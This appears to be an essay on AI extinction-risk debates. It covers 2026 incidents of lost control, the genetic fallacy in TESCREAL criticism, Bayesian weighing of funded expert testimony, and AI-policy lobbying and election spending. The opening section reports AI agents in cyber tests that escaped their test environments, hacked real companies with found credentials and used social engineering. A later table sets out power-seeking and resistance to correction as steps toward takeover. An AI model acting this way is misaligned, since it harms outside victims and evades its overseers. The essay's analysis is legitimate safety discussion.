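Critics often contrast present harms with "speculative" risks. The word can mean that something hasn't happened yet, or that there is little reason to think it will. A flood in a town below a cracked dam is speculative only in the first sense. Human extinction will always be speculative in that sense to anyone able to discuss it, so the critics need the second. Price adds that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. (How far that principle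 extends to tiny probabilities depends on the ethics discussed earlier.)

In 2023 the critics had good reason to consider loss of control speculative in both senses. The summary of the Bletchley roundtable on the subject described the AI systems of the time as "relatively easily controlled". Those systems needed a person to prompt them, usually failed at long plans, and could do little in the real world.

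By the summer of 2026 this description was out of date. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped its test environment by finding a previously unknown flaw in the software, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). It was the second such escape, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and OpenAI's staff didn't notice until Hugging Face reported the attack. SmarterX reports that the agent also broke into four accounts at other services, using credentials it found on the open web.

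Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. It found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had hacked outside companies. A contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet. Irregular's mistake also affected Meta, which had told a model to attack a fictitious company. The model broke into a real company whose website used the same name.

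Britain's AI Security Institute reported further cases, described in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute's researchers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. In one test, a Claude agent used social engineering (deceiving people to get access to a system).

The hacked companies have already been harmed by a kind of danger that critics had placed in the future. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three of the incidents at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. In each, a model went beyond its limits and acted against real systems without specific authorisation. Losing control of an AI system, at least briefly and on a small scale, is no longer speculative in either sense.

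These incidents make it harder to divide the subject between two camps. Safety researchers had warned that agents might escape from test environments without their makers noticing. But the incidents also fit what Gebru has said since 2023, that people should look at the company rather than the machine's supposed powers. Experts told Axios that preventable weaknesses in the test environments were to blame. Irregular's mistake was ordinary negligence, and making companies liable for their agents' break-ins would appeal to people on both sides. The incidents are also awkward for safety researchers because they happened during tests of dangerous abilities, so work intended to prevent future harm caused some now.

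The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) reports that members of Congress responded by demanding testimony and stricter oversight. Their response seems to address a present harm rather than distract from one, since the agents had already hacked companies. Someone campaigning against biased hiring software could still fairly complain that Congress had again turned its attention to a different problem.

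These incidents don't show that AI will cause extinction. To do that, a system would have to keep acting against people after they discovered it, and gain so much power that nobody could stop it. The testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards, and the models were trying to complete their assigned hacking tasks. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. The British researchers couldn't tell when their agent realised that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional.

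A system without independent goals may still be dangerous, because the argument from instrumental convergence requires only that it take harmful steps towards whatever goal it has. Breaking out of a test environment to finish a test is a small example. But Thorstad's reply still applies, since a system that seeks some power for a task doesn't necessarily seek all power.

Koçak and colleagues found that disputes about extinction are mostly about forecasts and causes, so people who disagreed before the hacks can accept all the facts about them and still disagree. An optimist can point out that people discovered these intrusions and that Irregular says it has fixed the problem. A pessimist can reply that OpenAI learned of its own agent's attack from the victim. An agent that resisted attempts to shut it down after it was discovered would be much stronger evidence for the pessimist than anything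 in these cases.

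## When the origin or funding of an idea counts against it

Defenders of AI safety often accuse Gebru and Torres of the genetic fallacy, judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Whether the charge is fair depends on how one reads their argument. The history they tell, of eugenicists and billionaires, could be used to argue for several conclusions. One is clearly mistaken, and another could be true even if AI is about to kill everyone.

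### The genetic fallacy

In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the example of somebody who believes that the cat is on the mat. The belief is true if the cat is there and false if it isn't, whether the believer is a priest or a convict, and whether the belief came from looking at the cat or from a blow to the head. Klement also imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive is poor, but her position may still be right. Likewise, if the position had cost her campaign donations, that would not prove it right.

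Philosophers usually explain the mistake by separating how people discover an idea from how they justify it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was poor evidence for the structure, but chemists then tested the idea and it held up. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, dates wide acceptance of the distinction between discovery and justification at least to a 1938 book by Hans Reichenbach.

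Klement thinks that textbooks go too far when they call all reasoning from origins fallacious. If someone with good eyesight believes a cat is there because they see it from a few feet away in daylight, the origin of the belief is an excellent reason to accept it. Using an origin to show that a belief is false is much harder. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, gives no good grounds for believing its answers, but they are still right about half the time. A belief's origin alone shows that it is probably false only if the process behind it produces more false beliefs than true ones. Klement calls such processes "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. One of his few examples is teenagers who are determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

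### Four possible conclusions

The critics' account of the movements and their money could lead to any of these claims:

- AI won't cause extinction, because eugenicists, transhumanists or billionaires came up with the idea.
- People who believe in the risk have no good grounds, because they would believe in it whether or not it was real.
- Experts deserve less trust when they warn of extinction if worried donors pay them.
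- The history and the money explain why the subject gets so much attention, whether or not the risk is real.

Only the claim that AI won't cause extinction is about AI. The others are about people, and evidence about people can support them.

### Whether bad ancestors make the risk unreal

Anyone who concludes from the movements' eugenics lineage that AI is safe would have to show that the movements' beliefs about technology are wrong more often than not. The relevant evidence is their forecasting record, which is mixed. At the Truthdig event, Gebru asked whether Yudkowsky hadn't once expected the Singularity in 2023. Torres replied that this was long ago and that Yudkowsky had since become more anxious about it. Her question was fair, because past misses are evidence about a forecaster's reliability. But Kurzweil bet in 2002 that a computer would pass for a human in conversation by 2029,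 and few people would now bet against him.

Torres clearly doesn't dismiss the risk. Brennan quotes Torres's warning that, unless technological progress slows down, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres's peer-reviewed article *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) examines whether and why extinction by a misaligned superintelligence would be bad. Someone who thought Julian Huxley's eugenics had settled the matter would have had no reason to write the warning or the article.

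Gebru is more dismissive of the risk, but her remark that sounds most like the fallacy is reasonable in context. When Torres said at the Truthdig event that effective altruists want to do the most good possible, Gebru answered that twentieth-century eugenicists had wanted that too. She meant that good intentions aren't evidence in anyone's favor, since nobody sets out "to be the most evil possible".

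A tweet Gebru posted in May 2023 is harder to defend. After Bengio wrote about "rogue AI", she said that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, noting that he was "prominently citing people like Nick Bostrom". But Bengio can cite a philosopher without joining his movement, and whether an AI system could go rogue doesn't depend on whom he cites. People of Color in Tech (2023), which reported the tweet, went further. The article says that more and more prominent people in technology fear superintelligent AI, and then objects that "these ideologies have deeply racist foundations". If a reader takes this as a reply to the fear, it is a genetic fallacy, because even a thoroughly racist movement could be right about the danger of AI.

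The critics' opponents are therefore objecting to an argument that people do make, although it appears more often in tweets and popular summaries than in Torres's longer work. *Against TESCREALISM*, a 2023 blog post, complains of "amorphous smears and the genetic fallacy" and asks whether a person whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist must be one too. But the post reasons in a somewhat similar way when it rejects the word "TESCREAL" partly because the people who use it always seem to be arguing for something "deeply idiotic".

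The movements' origins matter more for judging their values than for judging their forecasts. People often defend an ethical view by saying that it just seems right, assuming that it seems right because it is. Klement points out that a critic can properly answer by offering another explanation, such as the culture a person grew up in. If a philosopher says a universe full of posthumans would obviously be better than one without them, it is relevant that he was active on the Extropians' mailing list in his twenties. This doesn't show that he is wrong, but it makes his intuition weaker evidence. Gebru and Torres's *First Monday* paper is largely about the values behind AGI, so its history of eugenics is more relevant to that subject than to whether AI will kill people.

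### Beliefs that would be the same either way

In philosophy, a debunking argument attacks the grounds for a belief by pointing to what caused it. The Critical Thinking Academy's *An Argumentation Scheme for Debunking Arguments* (2025) describes it as tracing beliefs to an origin that would make their truth an accident. Guy Kahane, in "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" (2011), set out the usual form in two premises. The first is that some process explains why a person holds the belief, and the second is that this process doesn't track the truth. If both premises hold, the belief is unjustified, though it might still be true by luck.

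Gebru made several arguments of this kind at the Truthdig event. She said that a conversation with Max Tegmark had suddenly put Bengio in "full-blown Doomer mode". She called the fear of extinction a "secular religion" and wondered whether scientists adopt it because "they want to feel super important".

Bengio says ChatGPT changed his mind. But even if Tegmark persuaded him, conversation is one of the main ways people hear good arguments. To debunk Bengio's belief, Gebru would have to show that Tegmark would have persuaded him just as easily with bad arguments. She also mentioned that Bengio's brother, her former manager, holds "the complete opposite view". Their disagreement suggests that at least one of the brothers has misjudged the evidence, but it doesn't show which one.

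Her argument about Musk is stronger. She said that he predicts an apocalypse "whenever he feels like he cannot control a company" that is trying to build AGI. By her account, he did so when Google bought DeepMind, and again when Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and he signed the pause letter. She recalled that he announced his own AI company the day after the letter. He had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter came out, which if anything helps her case. If Musk's alarm depends on who owns the leading laboratory, it is a poor guide to how dangerous the technology is. Someone who sincerely feared AGI might also worry most when people he distrusted were close to building it. But because the pattern fits both sincere fear and a wish for control, listeners have good reason to give Musk's warnings little weight.

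The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a milder version of this problem in his own life. He studied at Oxford and, like most of his fellow students, accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Students at Harvard mostly rejected it, and he realised that he probably would have too if he had gone there. Many people who work on AI are in a similar position. A student who joined a reading group on *Superintelligence* in her first term might have become an AI ethicist if a different group had met that evening instead.

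Someone who discovers that her fear of AI extinction has a suspect origin has good reason to go back over the arguments. If they still look sound, it hardly matters where she first heard them. Roger White, who discussed such beliefs in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), doubted that facts about a belief's causes do much to undermine it on their own. The debunking argument works best against people who picked up the fear from friends and can't say what supports it, and the field probably has some of them. It is much weaker against someone who can explain the reasons for the fear.

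If a social origin were enough to discredit a belief, far too many beliefs would also be discredited. Nearly everyone acquires beliefs from teachers, friends and colleagues, including people who believe that the TESCREAL movements are dangerous. The Critical Thinking Academy distinguishes local debunking, which targets a limited set of beliefs, from global debunking, which threatens very wide areas of thought. To debunk only the fear of extinction, the critics need evidence that the people who share it are unusually insensitive to the truth.

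### What a funded warning is worth

Most people can't examine the arguments about AI in detail, so they rely on experts. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction is a single sentence followed by a list of names, and its only evidence is those signatures. Politicians still took it seriously. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind such warnings, notes that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen echoed the statement in a speech to the European Parliament.

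Someone who cites the signatures is arguing that a real danger best explains why so many experts fear extinction. Klement considers it respectable to argue from a belief to its truth in this way, but anyone who does so has to accept replies that explain the belief differently. If a Christian argues that so many people over so many centuries couldn't have been mistaken about Jesus, a critic may suggest that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains their belief better. If the critic is right, that argument fails, though Christianity may still be true. Likewise, a critic who responds to a list of worried experts by asking who pays them isn't committing the genetic fallacy.

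Gebru and Torres both question the experts' credibility in this way. Swoboda and colleagues cite a report in which Gebru doubted people who had switched from praising AI to warning about it. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres writes that critics of longtermism "will never get an EA grant", and that Avital Balwit would have lost her chances of future funding if she had agreed with Torres. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, whom Hendrix interviewed, wrote more broadly that a few industrialists, through their "power, wealth, and ideology", seem to limit what researchers can publish in mainstream computer science. If so, a reader can't judge a danger by counting papers, because some contrary papers may never have been published.

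A calculation shows how much such suspicions should matter. Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some risk is serious. An independent expert would warn about it with probability 0.8 if it is serious and 0.2 if it isn't. Out of 1,000 risks like this one, 100 are serious and the expert warns about 80 of them. The other 900 are not serious, but the expert warns about 180 of those too. The expert therefore gives 260 warnings, and 80 of them are correct:

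80 ÷ (80 + 180) ≈ 31%.

After hearing the warning, the listener should raise the probability from 10 to about 31 per cent.

Now suppose that a donor's money makes the expert warn with probability 0.7 even when the risk isn't serious. The expert still gives 80 correct warnings, but the number of false alarms rises from 180 to 630:

80 ÷ (80 + 630) ≈ 11%.

A listener who learns about the money should therefore go back almost to their starting estimate of 10 per cent, but not below it, because the expert is still slightly more likely to warn about a serious risk than about a harmless one. Suspect funding makes the warning weaker evidence, but the warning would be reassuring only if the expert warned more often about harmless risks than about serious ones, which is Klement's anti-reliable process.

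A long list of experts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If ten funded experts judge separately and all warn, the probability rises to about 30 per cent, so their warnings together are slightly weaker evidence than one independent expert's. If they also share a donor, an office and a reading list, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and their ten warnings may be little stronger evidence than a warning from one funded expert.

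Selective hiring can make testimony worthless as evidence even if everyone is sincere. Suppose a listener puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and knows that an institute employs only people who already feared extinction. The listener learns nothing from the employees' agreement and should keep the estimate at 10 per cent. The share of people who were worried before anyone decided whom to hire would be more useful.

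The probability of 0.7 is invented, and it assumes that funding has a severe effect. If funding raised the chance of a false alarm only from 0.2 to 0.3, the warning would still raise the listener's estimate from 10 to about 23 per cent. Nobody has measured whether 0.3 or 0.7 is closer to the true figure for AI safety researchers.

### Optimists and critics have funders too

Anyone who discounts funded warnings has to discount funded reassurance as well. Nick Clegg expressed scepticism about futuristic predictions while a senior executive at Meta, which was spending billions of dollars on AI. Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies and stands to lose money if governments slow them down. Suppose a company's expert would reassure the public with probability 0.7 even if the risk were serious, and 0.98 if it weren't. The table compares this person with the independent expert and the expert paid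 by worried donors. The listener starts at 10 per cent in every case, and all the probabilities are invented.

| Who speaks | What they do | Probability if the risk is serious | Probability if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | Warns | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Donor-funded expert | Warns | 0.8 | 0.7 | 11% |
| Independent expert | Reassures | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3% |
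| Company expert | Reassures | 0.7 | 0.98 | 7% |
| Company expert | Warns | 0.3 | 0.02 | 63% |

The company expert's reassurance lowers the estimate less than an independent expert's would. A warning from the same person is stronger evidence than anything else in the table, because employees rarely raise false alarms that could hurt their employer. This is the best argument for taking seriously the warnings of a scientist like Hinton, who worked at Google for a decade.

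The last row does not apply to every warning from a technology company. A chief executive who says that his product could end the world may frighten customers and invite regulation, but he also advertises how powerful it is. If the advertising matters more to him, he would give the warning whether or not it was true, and listeners should give it little weight. The speaker's knowledge also matters. If Klement's politician takes a position that loses her donations, she is probably sincere, but her sincerity is evidence about gun control only if she knows something about the subject.

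The critics of extinction research need the same scrutiny. The foundations that support DAIR, including Ford and MacArthur, want to reduce present harms, and they would have less reason to fund an institute that considered those harms minor beside extinction. Gebru's view that extinction is a distraction therefore suits her funders, just as a safety researcher's concern about extinction suits Coefficient Giving. But she was warning about the harms of language models before DAIR existed, and by her account Google fired her for it. There is also no public sign that Ford requires its grantees to hold any opinion about superintelligence. Funding counts against a claim to the extent that it makes someone more likely to make the claim when it is false, and we can't work out the size of that effect just from knowing that someone has a funder.

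Some replies to the funding argument fail for a related reason. *Against TESCREALISM* mocks Torres for criticising someone who had worked at an organisation that Peter Thiel helped to fund. By that logic, the post says, a donation from Thiel would make everyone at the Red Cross bad. This is a good answer to the idea that a donor's faults pass to the people he funds, but the Red Cross is a poor comparison for a research institute. Donated blood is equally useful to a patient whoever paid to store it, while a research institute mainly produces judgements, which a donor's preferences can affect.

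### Money as an explanation for attention

Gebru and Torres argue most convincingly when they use history and money to explain why extinction gets so much attention. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that the ideology "aligns very well with large corporations" and with its billionaire funders, because nobody tells them that they shouldn't be billionaires or should give their wealth away now. They can keep their companies and think of themselves as saving humanity. She used Musk as an example, saying that a racial discrimination case at his factory becomes a "small concern" compared with the end of the world.

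Funding could help explain why a danger gets so much attention even if the danger is real. For decades, American cigarette makers paid for research on causes of disease other than smoking, including viruses, genes and air pollution. Some of those causes were real, and many of the scientists were honest. The industry's money still helps explain why there were so many studies of them, and it gave the public a distorted picture. Such an explanation is evidence about how a society divides its attention, and it can justify spending more on neglected subjects, but it can't show that air pollution is harmless.

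However, this explanation is incomplete for AI. Torres recalled at the same event that getting people like Hinton and Bengio to take superintelligence seriously had once been a "huge struggle". Wealthy donors had been funding work on the subject for years, but attention rose sharply only after ChatGPT, so the money can't explain the timing by itself. The funding may explain why organisations, experts and ready-made proposals were available when journalists and ministers began to ask about extinction, while people with other worries had fewer staff to respond.

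### What people can check without trusting anyone

Torres's dispute with Balwit shows how little funding matters once the evidence is public. Balwit worked at Bostrom's institute, so her opinion that longtermism is harmless would deserve less weight. But anyone can read Bostrom's papers to check her complaint that Torres quoted him selectively.

Several of the most quoted reasons for fearing AI rest on testimony, including the 2023 statement, surveys of researchers, and probabilities such as Ord's one in ten. Companies' claims about models they haven't released are also testimony, because outsiders can't test those models. In all these cases it is reasonable to ask who pays the people concerned and whom they chose not to hire.

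The main argument that an AI system might take control doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* gives a short version. Companies are on course to build AI systems that outperform people at almost all important tasks. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world, and nobody can reliably specify or verify those goals. Losing control is therefore a plausible default outcome. Swoboda and colleagues set out a longer version, in which some steps are much easier to check than others.

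| Step | What people can check | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to specify exactly what an AI system should do | Recorded cases of systems that satisfied their instructions in unwanted ways | Whether better training will solve the problem |
| Systems with almost any goal will seek resources and avoid being shut down | The logic of the argument, and how agents behave in tests | Whether seeking some power leads to seeking all of it |
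| AI may improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence | How much AI speeds up AI research | Whether the improvement continues, and how fast |
| A system with the wrong goals will resist correction | Experiments in which people try to stop or retrain a model | Whether much more capable systems would behave the same way |
| People could not regain control from a superintelligence | Very little | Almost everything |

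The danger that people will misuse AI is easier to examine. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Fabio Urbina and others, who took an AI system for designing medicines and had it look for poisons instead. It generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. Chemists can assess those designs without knowing who funded the experiment, though the experiment didn't address the further problem of making and using such a weapon.

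Sceptics can also argue directly about the risk. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tests the links in the argument for extinction against what AI systems had actually done between 2023 and 2025. This is a much better way to challenge the argument than tracing it back to Galton, and new evidence can change the answer. El Louadi's record ends before the break-ins of 2026, when AI agents got out of their test environments and hacked real companies. Readers can weigh another objection, and the reply to it, without knowing who funded either side. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a truly superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Others reply that a system could understand those values without sharing them, as a confidence trickster understands his victims.

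Nobody can test the last step in the table without building a superintelligence and seeing whether people can stop it. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on the judgement of people who have thought about that step for a long time, and many of them get their salaries from worried donors or AI companies.

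## How the funding argument is used in the fight over AI regulation

Members of Congress also rely on people whose salaries come from donors worried about AI or from AI companies. In October 2023 a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The critics it quoted mostly wanted Congress to regulate AI systems already in use. Three years later, officials who want hardly any AI regulation make a similar argument about funding, and so does Torres, who wants the race to AGI to end.

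### The Washington fellows

The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had picked three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed that companies should need a licence to work on advanced AI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay the salaries of such fellows.

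Open Philanthropy also supported think tanks that advise Congress. In April and May 2023 it gave RAND $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend as RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, saw fit. That September, Matheny joined the trust that helps to govern Anthropic. In April 2023 a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in the Omidyar Network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the proposal was unfinished and that no funder could influence its recommendations.

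Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that all this would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that licensing would protect the few companies able to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress would legislate on AI only once before losing interest. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest and said that Open Philanthropy's fellows should not draft AI laws, given the organization's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

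Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that Horizon pursued no particular policy, didn't choose the offices where fellows worked and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document which said that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that applicants needn't share any particular worldview. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it was "misguided" to think that its funders or grantees wanted to make money. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic while sparing smaller companies.

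Politico documented the fellows' access well but did not identify a line that a fellow had put in any bill. The senators' offices said that the senators made their own decisions, though they would presumably have said this whether or not the fellows had influenced them. The critics' strongest complaint was about secrecy. Venkatasubramanian complained that the network was "all kind of hidden", and Horizon wouldn't say how much of its current funding came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of who was behind the fellows, which would be sensible even if the fellows were right about everything.

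Other outlets soon adapted the story. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, described the organisation as left-wing. That label does little to explain the dispute, since many of the critics were to the organisation's left. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later connected Horizon with the debate over limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which both effective altruists and national security hawks tend to support.

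### Attacks from the government and the right

In September 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collects several such attacks. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, accused the effective altruism movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called the ideology "dangerous". According to *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an essay in Imperial College London's student newspaper, an X account linked to the department also posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist, with a caption promising that the country would never be an effective altruist one.

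The administration resists AI regulation because it fears losing ground to China and because a slowdown could bring down a stock market that depends heavily on AI. Forlini argues that attacking effective altruists is a way to discredit the wider worry about AI before it turns into law. The movement's makeup makes it an easy target. In a 2024 survey, 70 per cent of its members leaned left, 75 per cent were white and nearly 69 per cent were men. But these facts don't affect whether a slowdown is wise. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both warned loudly about AI the week before the article appeared, and Altman, at least, is hard to dismiss as a spokesman for effective altruists.

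The officials mostly attacked an ideology. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026), an investigation for the conservative Stanford Review, also tried to trace the funding. It alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, and begins with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the two companies disclosed on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the House, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July some 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to help slow automated AI development.

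Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang traces their connections to effective altruism. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, an odd connection to effective altruism because that institute champions faster technological progress.

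These connections are real, and they show that people who wanted a slowdown knew each other and were ready to act when the hack became public. They don't show that anyone planned the events. OpenAI disclosed the attack after its agents had broken into another company, and Obernolte was amending a bill, so some of the legislative work had started earlier. The article's best evidence concerns Anthropic, the largest contributor to Obernolte's campaign and the second largest to Lieu's. Its donations are a better reason for concern than a person's forum account because Anthropic has money at stake in what Congress decides.

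The Review's method would also discredit the Review itself, because Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded the newspaper in 1987. That connection does not show that its reporters serve the TESCREAL movements.

### Attacks from the left and from opponents of AGI

Writers on the left use many of the same facts to argue that the movement does too little to restrain the industry. In Jacobin, Jacob Davis complains that effective altruists fund one another. He also argues that research on interpretability and on training models with human feedback has improved the companies' products but failed to solve alignment, and he doubts that the problem is neglected, given Anthropic's enormous valuation. He does not object to the movement's older practice of buying bed nets.

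Davis accuses effective altruists of helping AI companies, while the Stanford Review accuses them of trying to hold the companies back. Both can be partly right, because donors fund technical research that the companies can use as well as groups that lobby for limits on them. A critic who looks at only one kind of grant can make the movement seem either to serve the industry or to oppose it.

In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) presents the TESCREAL argument to people who work on technology policy. She admits that until 2025 she thought these ideas too far-fetched to be worth debating. She now thinks that the believers are in power, and that civil society has to confront both what she calls the "AI cult" and an anti-democratic movement known as the Dark Enlightenment. Her main target is billionaires such as Musk, and she wants people who care about human rights,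 democracy or the environment to push back. Her essay treats the expectation that AI will transform the world as another product of the cult. That is risky because her readers will need policies for this transformation if it happens.

Opponents of AGI have a different complaint about the movement. Williams argues that it is both "too open to handing the future to AI" and too close to the companies, and wants humanists to lead instead. In the same magazine, *AI Frontiers*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines. Torres has made a similar argument for years, but Hendrycks organised the 2023 statement on extinction, and Open Philanthropy gave his centre $5.2 million in 2022. At least one large grantee evidently feels free to attack the philosophy of people close to the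 donors.

Jaan Tallinn's motives are hard to explain simply. He stood to make a fortune from Anthropic's listing, yet in September he told people at the United Nations that the industry's direction terrified him. Mathur quotes his defence of the investment: "I'm investing because I'm terrified AI will kill us all." Mathur is inclined to believe him but suspects that effective altruists who call for a regulator also expect to have a say in its decisions.

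Torres opposes both the race to AGI and the movement that warns about it, and is founding what Torres calls an "anti-TESCREAL institute". In November it had no name or website and was looking for donors. Torres hopes the institute can influence newly elected young progressives in Congress by explaining the ideologies behind the attempt to build a "Digital God". If the institute succeeds, it will have donors who like its conclusions and allies in congressional offices, as Horizon does. Those ties wouldn't make it corrupt, but its critics will be able to map them in the same kind of diagram.

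Torres's position also has a practical difficulty. The administration attacks effective altruists because it wants American companies to win the AI race. Torres attacks them too, but wants the race to stop. A member of Congress who learns only that a suspect movement is behind calls for a slowdown will probably vote against it. Companies can go on building more powerful systems unless somebody stops them, so discrediting the best-organised group that asks for limits helps the companies until another group can take its place. Williams and Torres both want to build such a group, but the companies are continuing their work in the meantime.

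### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software developer's blog, that the thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike got when he left OpenAI.

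Anthropic's staff largely agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" but, as paddo points out, then published a plan to keep building.

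Doubts about the story came from opposite political directions. Within two days, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become much more complicated. Wang lists the resignation among the events that effective altruists "instrumentalize" to gain influence. Torres, who linked to a Wall Street Journal report, suspected that TESCREAL people had coordinated the publicity, which is different from arranging for Coxon to resign.

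Coxon's resignation looks sincere. Mills (2026), who interviewed him, reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he gave up his equity to leave. His stock options would have vested two months later, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. That would have been in November, the month Anthropic went public. Coxon told Mills, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He knew about that pressure first-hand, but he had no such special knowledge of whether the race will end in extinction.

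Organised publicity is quite possible. Coxon may have told friends in advance, and people at safety organisations may have agreed to repost him. Proving this would require messages or drafts showing who knew beforehand and what they planned. Even if proven, it would explain only part of the attention. If the figures for the two threads are right, Leike's got about six million views in 2024, when he was much better known in AI safety than Coxon and the same community could spread his posts. By September 2026 the public had also heard about AI agents breaking into real companies, and Coxon's employer conceded most of his case within days. Those differences probably brought his thread more attention than any coordination.

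Any coordination would matter mainly if the participants hid something that affects Coxon's credibility, such as a payment to him. *Pacing the Frontier* named the two non-profits that supported it. Trade unions and churches also help whistleblowers with publicity, write open letters, draft bills and wait for a moment when lawmakers will listen. Zwetsloot and Levine gave a similar answer in 2023, pointing out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for congressional fellows. That September, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and other groups had held their own briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights.

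Describing the funding as ordinary politics answers the charge of conspiracy, but it doesn't address Raji's complaint that one side had far more money. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a follow-up to the 2023 investigation, quotes a critic who called the funding of AI policy fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided". Such imbalances are often part of ordinary politics, and people who object to them in other industries can reasonably object to this one.

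### Election spending

By 2026 the AI industry was itself spending heavily on elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the cryptocurrency industry's spending at $170 million, more than twice as much.

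Two networks, each with a separate arm for each party, dominated the AI spending.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic ($20 million to an affiliated non-profit); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
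| Spending on Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Affiliate that can hide its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

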